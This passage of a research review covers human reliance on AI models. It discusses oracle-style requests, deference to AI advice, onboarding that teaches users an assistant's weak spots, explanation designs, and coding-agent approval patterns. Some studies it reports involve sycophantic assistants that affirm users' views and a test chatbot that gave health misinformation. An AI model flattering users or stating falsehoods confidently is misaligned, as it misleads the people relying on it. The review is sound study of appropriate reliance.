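| Writing something | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

The typology describes how people ask, so the two requests in each row can be about the same subject. The researchers counted only explicit requests, so they excluded messages like "I am feeling sad", even though the writer may want advice.

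The ghost-writer role is the least like an oracle, because the person in the example has already decided not to go and asks the AI only for the wording. Treating the AI as an oracle goes further, since the person also relies on it as an authority on what to believe or do.

### Calibration without a correct answer

Some questions, such as whether to quit a job, have no agreed right answer because they depend on the person's values and on facts that keep changing. The assistant's answers to these questions can't be scored for accuracy, so there is no accuracy rate for the user's trust to match, and researchers can't count cases of overreliance or underreliance.

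This problem is more serious for some roles than others. Whether a friend is upset is a matter of fact, and the user can ask her. A user who did this regularly could learn how well the assistant interprets that friend's messages. It is much harder, even in principle, to check whether a boundary is unreasonable.

Cheng and colleagues therefore measure how much of the judgement people ask the AI to make, which is part of the process, rather than the outcome. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a request isn't the same as reliance. One user may ask for a decision and ignore it, while another asks for five options and takes the first. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also don't say which questions people ought to answer for themselves.

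*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 UK adults. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but the advice didn't improve their well-being. Well-being is one possible proxy for whether advice was correct, though advice can be sound without making anyone happier.

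People don't accept everything an assistant tells them, however. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that language models persuaded people about everyday moral dilemmas as much as human advisers did, although people rated the humans as more trustworthy. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), which summarises this work, people seldom adopted advice that came with bad justifications. This gives users some protection, but a fluent model can give good-sounding reasons for bad advice.

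### How common oracle requests are

Cheng and colleagues counted these requests by having a language model label each message with one of the eight roles or "not applicable". The model's labels matched those of human experts on just over 70% of a test sample, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

They first applied it to about 68,000 public prompts. Around 60,000 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, after a filter removed prompts with nothing personal in them. The rest came from ThoughtTrace, a set of conversations that 1,058 people had with various models in 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fit one of the eight roles.

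Among those, more than 90% of requests about beliefs were oracle requests. Requests about actions were more evenly split, with oracle requests making up about 45% of those about choosing what to do and just over half of those about writing. People evidently do ask for options when planning, but they nearly always ask for the answer when they want to understand or judge a situation.

The public data can't show a trend from 2023 to 2026, because WildChat ends in 2024 and ThoughtTrace covers a single period. Within WildChat, the shares of interpreter and evaluator requests rose and the share of strategist requests fell. Across all prompts, including those with no role, only the rise in interpreter requests remained statistically significant.

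The longer trend comes from 52 people who donated their chat histories, which contain 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among their personal requests, the share of oracle requests rose steadily, with a correlation with time of 0.80. Decision-maker and interpreter requests increased most clearly.

Oracle requests rose from 7.3% of all the donors' messages in the first three months to 13.0% in the last three, but this trend could be due to chance. The first period had only 82 messages from three people, and six of those messages were oracle requests. The last had 23,714 messages from all 52 donors. Cheng and colleagues point out that some of the rise may reflect who was using AI at each point, or changes in the models. The donors were also all regular users of AI for personal matters.

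Among oracle requests in the last two years of the donated data, evaluator requests rose for both work and relationships, while decision-maker requests rose only for work. Ghost-writer requests declined for both.

### What donors believed about their own use

Before they saw any analysis, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Across the group, decision-maker ranked fourth in the self-reports but first in the chat histories, while deliberator ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the histories.

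Donors mostly erred by ranking oracle roles too low. In 48% of the cases where an oracle role was among a donor's three most frequent, the donor had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out. The figure for other roles was 17%.

Part of this gap may come from the survey's wording, which described the deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment." A donor who often looks up facts before making up their mind could honestly rank the role highly, while the labelling model would assign no role to purely factual questions. The wording is a weaker explanation for why so many donors missed how often they asked the AI to decide for them.

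After seeing the analysis, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" When asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI as an oracle, but nobody checked whether they did. Twenty-five donors thought they already used AI about the right amount, and 23 thought they used it too much.

These results are about how well people know their own habits, not how well they know the assistant's weaknesses. But someone who doesn't notice that they are handing over decisions has little reason to check how those decisions turned out.

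### A known AI and a supposed human

Cheng and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 520 people who were undecided about something, such as whether to apply for a demanding job or contact someone they had lost touch with. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss it with an AI or with what they believed was another participant. The supposed participant was really one of the same three AI models, instructed to act like a person.

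| | Known AI | Supposed human |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle requests as a share of all messages | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| People who sent at least one | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| People who sent two or more | 38.3% | 20.5% |
| First messages that were oracle requests | 29.7% | 26.4% |

Because of the random assignment, the difference in overall rates can't come from the kind of people in each group. It could come from the groups' different beliefs about their partner, from the partner's different writing when it was acting like a person, or both.

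The first message helps to separate these causes, because people wrote it before they had seen any reply. The gap in first messages was only three points and could easily be chance, but with about 260 people in each group, the true gap could be as large as 11 points. The experiment is good evidence that people make more oracle requests in a conversation with an AI, but it doesn't settle whether the belief that the partner is an AI is enough to have this effect. In the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues, that belief made little difference to persuasion.

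Although one group made more oracle requests, both groups rated their partner as about equally trustworthy, and their leanings on the decision shifted by about the same amount. People who sent at least one oracle request shifted more than those who sent none, but that is a correlation, and they may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

The evidence on warmth is also correlational. Before the conversation, people in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI, and a language model rated how warm each metaphor was. People whose metaphor was one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of sending an oracle request. If 65% of a group send one, 55% higher odds would correspond to about 75%. People who gave more positive metaphors were also more likely to send one, but this link was weaker.

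Cheng and colleagues suggest that people turn to AI as an oracle because they see it as both warm and competent. But people may also come to see a chatbot as warm because it has given them helpful personal advice. Khadpe and colleagues randomly assigned people different descriptions of a travel bot. Researchers could settle this question by doing the same and then counting how often each group used the bot as an oracle.

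### Assistants that favour one point of view

There is better causal evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects how people use it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a challenging one that argued against them, or a neutral one that presented several perspectives. Cheng and colleagues later labelled 95,405 messages from 1,015 of these people.

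Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI and 5.5% of messages to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% for the neutral one. The difference is reliable but small. Each person sent about 94 messages, so a biased AI led to roughly one extra oracle request per person over three weeks.

The similar figures for the two biased assistants suggest that flattery isn't the whole explanation. Both took a side and gave judgements more often than the neutral AI did. Users may learn from such replies that they can ask for a judgement. Over time, people increasingly asked the sycophantic AI what situations meant and the challenging one what was right. Oracle requests to the sycophantic AI rose over the three weeks, but this trend wasn't clearly different from the weaker one for the neutral AI.

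People may nevertheless prefer an assistant that takes their side. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Developers can make an assistant act less like an oracle. Cheng and colleagues did this by telling models that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, and by retraining four small models. In a test with 198 people, participants chose the retrained models' replies over the originals 46% of the time. This rose to 53% when they were asked to choose the reply that would help them develop their own interpretation. Both figures are close to an even split.

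### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Factual questions have right answers, so researchers can check whether deference leads people to wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the AI model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong.

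In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a replication with recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also varied whether participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. Those with the incentive earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

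| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (answer shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (answer shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

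People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

Payment helped somewhat. People asked for the AI's advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3) and got more answers right. In Experiments 3 and 4, they also declined to answer more often. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, there was no sign that payment did less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available. Even with payment, people with AI declined far less often than people without it.

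This was costly under the payment rule. In Experiment 3, people with AI were right 16% of the time and wrong about 76% of the time, and they lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such deference can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. In the unpaid part of Experiment 2, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average. Someone with a 76% chance of being right should answer, since under the payment rule that would earn about 5 cents per question. Their mistake was being that confident. People without AI rated their confidence at 30 and were right 28% of the time, so their average confidence almost matched their accuracy until the AI's answers became available.

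Misplaced trust could therefore explain much of the result, although Marcoccia and colleagues can't rule out that having any answer available makes people more willing to commit to one. The experiments also don't show how much harm AI does in general. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered these questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. If the advice had usually been right, fewer "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement.

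### Conversational style and checking

An assistant's conversational manner can add to its authority even when its answers are absurd. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people each asked one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which replied with misinformation. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

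Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. People are less likely to apply that assumption to a chatty assistant because it seems less like a machine.

The experiment also compared four designs: no checking feature, an icon warning that the answer might be wrong, an optional button to verify it, and a compulsory one. The icon alone didn't help, and only people who pressed a button became more sceptical. Nearly half pressed the button when it was optional. They may have been more doubtful already, so the compulsory button is the fairer test. Since the assistant's answer was always false, the study can't show whether checking made people more discerning or just more suspicious.

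*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) comes closer to testing this because it includes both right and wrong answers. In the experiment, 199 people were given six hard factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. The chatbot was neutral in tone for some people and used emojis and friendly phrases for others. When it was wrong, the warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it. The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large, though it could just about be chance. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

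Participants were free to consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. Most people therefore had a fixed habit of checking or not checking, rather than choosing which answers to check. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less, so the people most likely to rely on them too much were also the least likely to discover that they were doing so.

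Visiting websites didn't predict better answers, but consulting another AI tool did. This pattern may not hold for other questions, because Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which web sources conflict and used common wrong answers from search results as the chatbot's mistakes.

### When deferring is reasonable

Using an assistant as an oracle is sometimes reasonable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the strongest argument for it, which philosophers first made about human experts. The argument is that if a source is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often if you adopt its judgement outright instead of combining it with your own.

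Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of two-option questions and a user on 60%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the assistant will be right in 86% of those disagreements. A user who always defers to the assistant will be right 90% of the time, while one who sides with it in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements will be right 75% of the time.

Lange's main objection is that no source considers everything, and that AI makes this harder to notice because it shows few signs of doubt and its reasoning is often hidden. He therefore proposes that people defer to a system with an established record unless one of four conditions holds:

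- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system probably didn't consider.

This is a sensible rule, but its first two conditions require the user to know roughly where the error boundary lies. Participants in the film experiments had no obvious way to know this, because a question about the colour of a uniform looks like something a general assistant can answer, and nothing in the reply showed that it was wrong. Without feedback, they could have followed Lange's rule and still accepted nearly every wrong answer. Lange thinks few current systems warrant this kind of deference, and names closely tested medical imaging tools as some of those that come closest.

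The fourth condition is the most important one for personal questions. The assistant knows only what the user has told it, and the user usually knows far more about the job or friend they are asking about. This gap hardly matters for a small choice, such as how to spend an evening, because a poor answer does little harm and asking saves the effort of deciding. When the choice is whether to leave a job or a partner, the fact that should settle it may be one the user left out, and an assistant's accuracy on factual questions is no evidence that it has guessed that fact.

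## Teaching users where the assistant fails before they rely on it

To follow Lange's rule for deferring to an AI system, users need to know roughly where the system goes wrong, and many have little chance to find out for themselves. The developer has tested the system and could tell them. Onboarding is whatever a developer or employer tells users, shows them or has them practise before they rely on an assistant. Early results from trials of onboarding are mixed. The trials mostly measure how accurate people's decisions are, though a few test directly whether people learn where the system fails.

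### Choosing examples to teach from

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that people decide whether to use an AI on a new question by recalling similar questions and doing what worked on those, and that they fall back on a habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure, if nothing similar comes to mind. A lesson therefore needs an example and an indication of how similar a new question must be for the example to apply, which the researchers treat as a radius around the example.

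Their method builds a set of lessons one at a time:

1. It takes questions with known answers and marks whether the person or the AI is likelier to get each one right.
2. For every possible example and radius, it calculates how many mistakes a simulated user would avoid after learning that lesson.
3. It keeps the best lesson and repeats the search for the next.

If each radius covers only questions with the same right choice, the lessons have no exceptions, and the researchers prove that the set achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the greatest possible reduction in mistakes. For example, if an untaught user would make 40 mistakes and the best possible lessons would cut this to 20, the method cuts it to 27 or fewer. The proof holds only for users who learn as the model assumes.

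In each lesson, the person first answers a question, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether using the AI was the better choice. They next see two contrasting examples from near the edge of the region, along with words typical of it. Finally, they write a rule for that kind of question.

The researchers tried this with 150 online workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group took nine of these lessons. A second group learned from examples chosen by an older method, without the contrasting pairs. A third had no lessons but, unlike the other two, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct one.

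| | New lessons | Older method | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The new lessons taught people when to answer for themselves but hardly taught them when to use the AI. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so people who left questions to it at random would have scored about 47% on those questions. The taught group scored 51%.

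Only 25 of the 50 people in that group wrote correct rules, compared with 14 of 50 under the older method. Some rules were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at questions about musicians. People with correct rules scored 62.8 overall and the rest scored 53.5, though those with correct rules may just have been more careful. They scored only 53 on the questions they left to the AI, when following their rules would have scored close to 100 on the topics they had studied, so they evidently didn't always apply the rules they knew.

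The method also works better when it has data on where users go wrong. In simulations, taught users ended 6.4 points short of perfect choices when the method had full information and 13.5 points short when it lacked data on which questions they would get wrong, compared with 16.7 points short without teaching. The trial with real people ran without this data, so its results may understate how well the method can work.

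### Describing the weak regions in words

Half the participants had drawn the wrong lesson, so the next version supplied the descriptions. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first recorded how well people did alone and when they chose to use the AI. Their program then turned each image or question into a list of numbers, with similar items close together, and searched for regions where changing people's habit of using or ignoring the AI would prevent the most mistakes. A region could be neither tiny nor huge, and the same choice had to be right for most of its items.

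A language model then described each region from 15 examples inside it and five outside. To improve the description, the program found the outside example that fitted it best and the inside example that fitted it worst, and had the model revise it. One region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the model described the highways as clear, and in a further round it added that they were uncongested.

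In each lesson, users tried one example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the example's region, saw how accurate people and the AI were there, and could browse other examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested this on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. During the test, some participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever an item fell in a known region.

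| Condition | Traffic lights, % right | Exam questions, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Simpler lessons | 80.4 | not tested |

On traffic lights, the full lessons added 5.4 points to the accuracy of people working with the AI, the only statistically significant gain. The simpler lessons, which gave practice and feedback on regions found by another method but left out the descriptions, added 3.2 points. The difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be chance, so the trial is reasonable evidence that onboarding helps but weak evidence that the descriptions add anything to practice.

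People who saw recommendations after the lessons pressed the "Use AI" button 67% of the time, compared with 26% after the lessons alone, but were no more accurate. On the exam questions, recommendations without lessons added six seconds per question and lowered accuracy by five percentage points, although that drop wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The lessons had no effect on the exam questions either. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already showed when it was unsure, and that it outperformed the participants by too much for lessons to matter. All participants, including those who received no lessons, had also read a card giving the AI's accuracy overall and on some kinds of item. The trial therefore measured what lessons add to such a card, and the card may have helped.

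### Trying again with language models

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason the exam lessons had failed. One possibility was that language models' errors have no pattern worth teaching. To check, they used two measures:

coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ right answers within it

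A pattern with low coverage isn't worth remembering, and one with a low error ratio would warn people off a model that is usually right. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. On a set of school mathematics problems grouped by skill, five skills reached this minimum for GPT-3.5 Turbo and together covered 38% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one did, and it covered 11%. Users of GPT-4o would have less to memorize, but they would also catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but even more scattered errors in newer models would be a problem for onboarding.

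Another possibility is that the participants studied inaccurate descriptions. A second model rated descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the known patterns. Descriptions from the 2023 method never averaged above 3.25, while those produced by simply showing a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common scored as high as 4.5.

Stringham and colleagues then used a different measure, asking 20 people, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI on each of 20 exam questions. The participants studied the descriptions from the 2023 trial and answered again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large. This is direct evidence of learning, but the study had no untaught group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

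The gain was also uneven. People's predictions rose from 13% to 87% correct on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where predictions got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit, much like the person who decided that the AI was "good at people".

Even people who learn well where an AI fails may not become more accurate. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is still right two thirds of the time. Participants in the 2023 trial got 53% of the exam questions right on their own, so someone like them who followed the rule "don't use the AI for this" would usually do worse. A warning is useful only to someone with a better alternative, such as a reliable source or a colleague who knows the subject.

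### Short warnings and lower expectations

A single sentence might give users some of the benefit of a full lesson in less time. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, placed short descriptions beside the items they applied to, such as that the AI was right only 20% of the time on that type of item. Users therefore didn't have to remember or recognize the pattern themselves.

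The 225 participants labelled satellite images, identified birds or judged whether hotel reviews were fake. A simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary items, but on only 40% of items in one group and 20% in another. In the review task, these two groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

People who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people with no AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people with no AI were already right about 90% of the time. But they weren't significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without the descriptions. The descriptions clearly helped with two similar kinds of woodpecker, where the AI's errors misled people who hadn't seen a description.

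The descriptions didn't help with the weak groups of reviews. A review is either fake or genuine, so participants could have been right 80% of the time by reversing the answers of an AI that was right 20% of the time, but they evidently didn't. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know what to do with the warning, and recommend descriptions that are simple, cover common or serious failures, and make clear how to respond. For people with descriptions, accuracy on reviews rose by about 0.6 points per item over the 30 items, so some may have worked out what to do.

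Ratings of trust and helpfulness were about the same with and without descriptions, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect seen with the woodpeckers.

Lowering expectations is a more modest aim. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) designed ways to prepare people for the mistakes of an AI scheduling assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. These significantly increased acceptance of the assistant. Mohanty's summary of the paper (2020) lists three such techniques and says the study also compared false alarms with missed requests at the same overall accuracy. Finch's summary (2020) describes one technique as an indicator of the assistant's accuracy.

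People's judgments of accuracy depended heavily on which errors the assistant tended to make, so a single accuracy figure omits something they care about. Like the travel-bot study by Khadpe and colleagues, this work suggests that modest expectations make people more satisfied, but not that people learn which requests the assistant will get wrong.

### Explaining how the assistant works

A developer might instead explain how the system works and leave users to infer its weaknesses. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Two suggestions in every set of five contained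 a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake.

The second group understood the system better, according to a short quiz, and found it easier to use. But their letters contained moderately more errors per word, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. Rismani and colleagues suggest that feeling well informed may have made these people trust the assistant too much.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, and raters found their letters equally good apart from the errors. A higher share of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group were faulty, but that difference could be due to chance, and a pilot with eight people had found the opposite. The better-informed group also had fewer native English speakers, ten of 24 compared with 16 in the other group. The researchers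 didn't find that native language significantly affected which suggestions people accepted, but a study this small could easily miss such an effect.

The longer video also didn't tell people that the suggestions would contain mistakes, or what kind. Someone who knows that a program predicts a likely next sentence still has to notice a misspelled word. The study gives reason to doubt that a general understanding of how a program works protects users from its errors, but it didn't test teaching users beforehand where the program fails.

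### Help at the moment of use

Most assistants give users help with each answer, usually an explanation, instead of lessons beforehand on where the assistant fails. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

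The content of an explanation also seems to matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between the user's answer and the AI's by 12%. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), neither of two kinds of explanation changed people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

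*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with stated probabilities for each possible answer. In one experiment, 80 university students answered ten logic questions from the US law-school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Right overall |
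|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate overall than each of the other groups. They may also have been better at correcting errors. The paper reports a significant difference between the groups on this, but it gives exactly the same test statistic as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly.

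The pattern was different when 100 students worked on visual puzzles in an experiment. Those without AI got 25% right and those with it got between 54% and 61%, but no type of help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. People who saw probabilities corrected 38% of the AI's errors and people who saw its explanations corrected 16%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

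Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of help depends on the task. That seems likely, since a verbal argument is easier to check against a written question than against a pattern of shapes. But the experiments also used different AI systems, and on the law-school questions the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Users can spot likely errors from these probabilities only if they are lower when the AI is likely to be wrong.

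*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who couldn't easily check an AI's answers. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged the AI's answers to eight very hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
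|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues measure false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They conclude that one-sided explanations increase it, but it was highest when people saw no explanation at all. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only four, a slight improvement in judgement.

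Showing arguments on both sides looks best, since people who saw them accepted right answers more often and wrong answers less often. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers, compared with the group given no explanation, could easily be chance. The idea deserves a larger trial. Neither this experiment nor those by Cohen and colleagues tested whether people had learned to spot errors once the help was removed.

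General disclaimers, such as a line under every reply saying that the assistant can make mistakes, have less evidence behind them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. Similarly, Palod and colleagues cite a study in which several methods for improving reliance reduced overreliance but didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon had no effect by itself. In the two-task example, reducing reliance on the assistant equally for both tasks wouldn't improve accuracy either.

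### Which design advice has been tested

The *Mental Models* chapter of Google's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) recommends setting expectations before first use and introducing people to the product in stages. In the chapter's worksheet, design teams write an onboarding message and test whether users understand cause and effect in the product. Microsoft's series on applying its guidelines for human–AI interaction begins with setting the right expectations at first use.

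The experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues supports the advice on expectations, but only as a way to raise acceptance.

Indirect evidence supports testing whether users understand the message. In the experiment by Kloft and colleagues, people expected less of an AI when they had to pass a quiz on a warning about it. Half of the people in the 2021 lessons wrote down the wrong rule. However, people who did better on the quiz about the writing assistant left more errors in their letters. A useful quiz would therefore ask users to predict which requests the assistant will get wrong, rather than ask how it works.

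None of the trials described here compared onboarding in stages with onboarding in a single session. Staging seems sensible for an assistant that changes every few weeks, but so far only designers' judgement supports it.

### An introduction for a contract-review assistant

A company could combine these ideas. Suppose it has built an assistant that reads contracts for small businesses. The assistant and all its figures are invented. The introduction begins with its field:

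> This assistant finds the payment, termination and liability terms in supply contracts. We have not tested it on leases or employment contracts.

It then shows one failure:

> In this contract, clause 9 limits liability to £50,000, but a later amendment raises the limit to £500,000. The assistant gave the limit as £50,000. It often makes this kind of mistake, so when a clause refers to another document, it's safer to read both yourself.

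The example follows the advice of Cabrera and colleagues because it describes a serious, easily recognized failure and includes an instruction. Most users can follow that instruction, so they have a better alternative to the assistant's answer.

Next, the user practises on ten clauses. For each, they choose whether to accept the assistant's answer or open the documents, and then see the correct answer. Five of the clauses depend on another document. One of the others mentions a schedule that only lists delivery addresses, so that users don't apply the rule to every clause that mentions a schedule. The user then writes the rule in their own words and repeats any clauses they got wrong.

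After that, the software keeps a record of the answers the user has checked:

| Question | Answers checked | Assistant right |
|---|---|---|
| Payment dates | 40 | 39 |
| Liability limit within one clause | 25 | 23 |
| Liability limit that another document changes | 15 | 6 |
| Lease terms | 0 | no record |

The assistant was right on 85% of all the checked answers, so a user who saw only that figure would miss the area where it got just six of 15 right. The record should also show the uncertainty in each rate, since six right out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 68%. The software should pick some of the answers to check at random, because a user who checked only suspicious ones would make the assistant look less accurate than it is. The software should also start a new record after each update to the assistant.

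The evidence for the four parts differs a good deal.

| Part | Evidence so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Stated field | Weak: the "AI nurse" label had no average effect on ratings | Whether a stated limit reduces reliance outside the field |
| One shown failure | Mixed: short descriptions helped with woodpeckers but not with reviews | Whether a single example is enough |
| Practice with answers | Best of the four: a gain on traffic lights, though none on exam questions | Contracts, and current assistants |
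| Record by task | Indirect: feedback changes how much people rely on an adviser | Whether people consult a record and act on it |

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also cites a result that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence it states.

No published trial appears to have tested the four parts together. In a simple trial, some users would get the whole introduction and others only the statement of the field. Researchers would then count the wrong answers each group accepted and the right ones it rejected, separately for clauses that depend on another document and clauses that don't.

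## What people learn from using an assistant in real work

Onboarding takes minutes or hours, but people may use an assistant for years, so most of what they learn about its weak spots has to come from ordinary use. Studies of ordinary use mostly record what people believed, approved or checked, and very few test whether people got better at telling right output from wrong. The most detailed data are about coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves.

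### More approvals and more interruptions

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action. Users could turn on automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it was working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.)

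Anthropic suggests that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10% of turns, and a new user interrupts 40% of those turns and 1% of the others. The user then interrupts about 5% of all turns. At least three changes could each raise this to about 9%.

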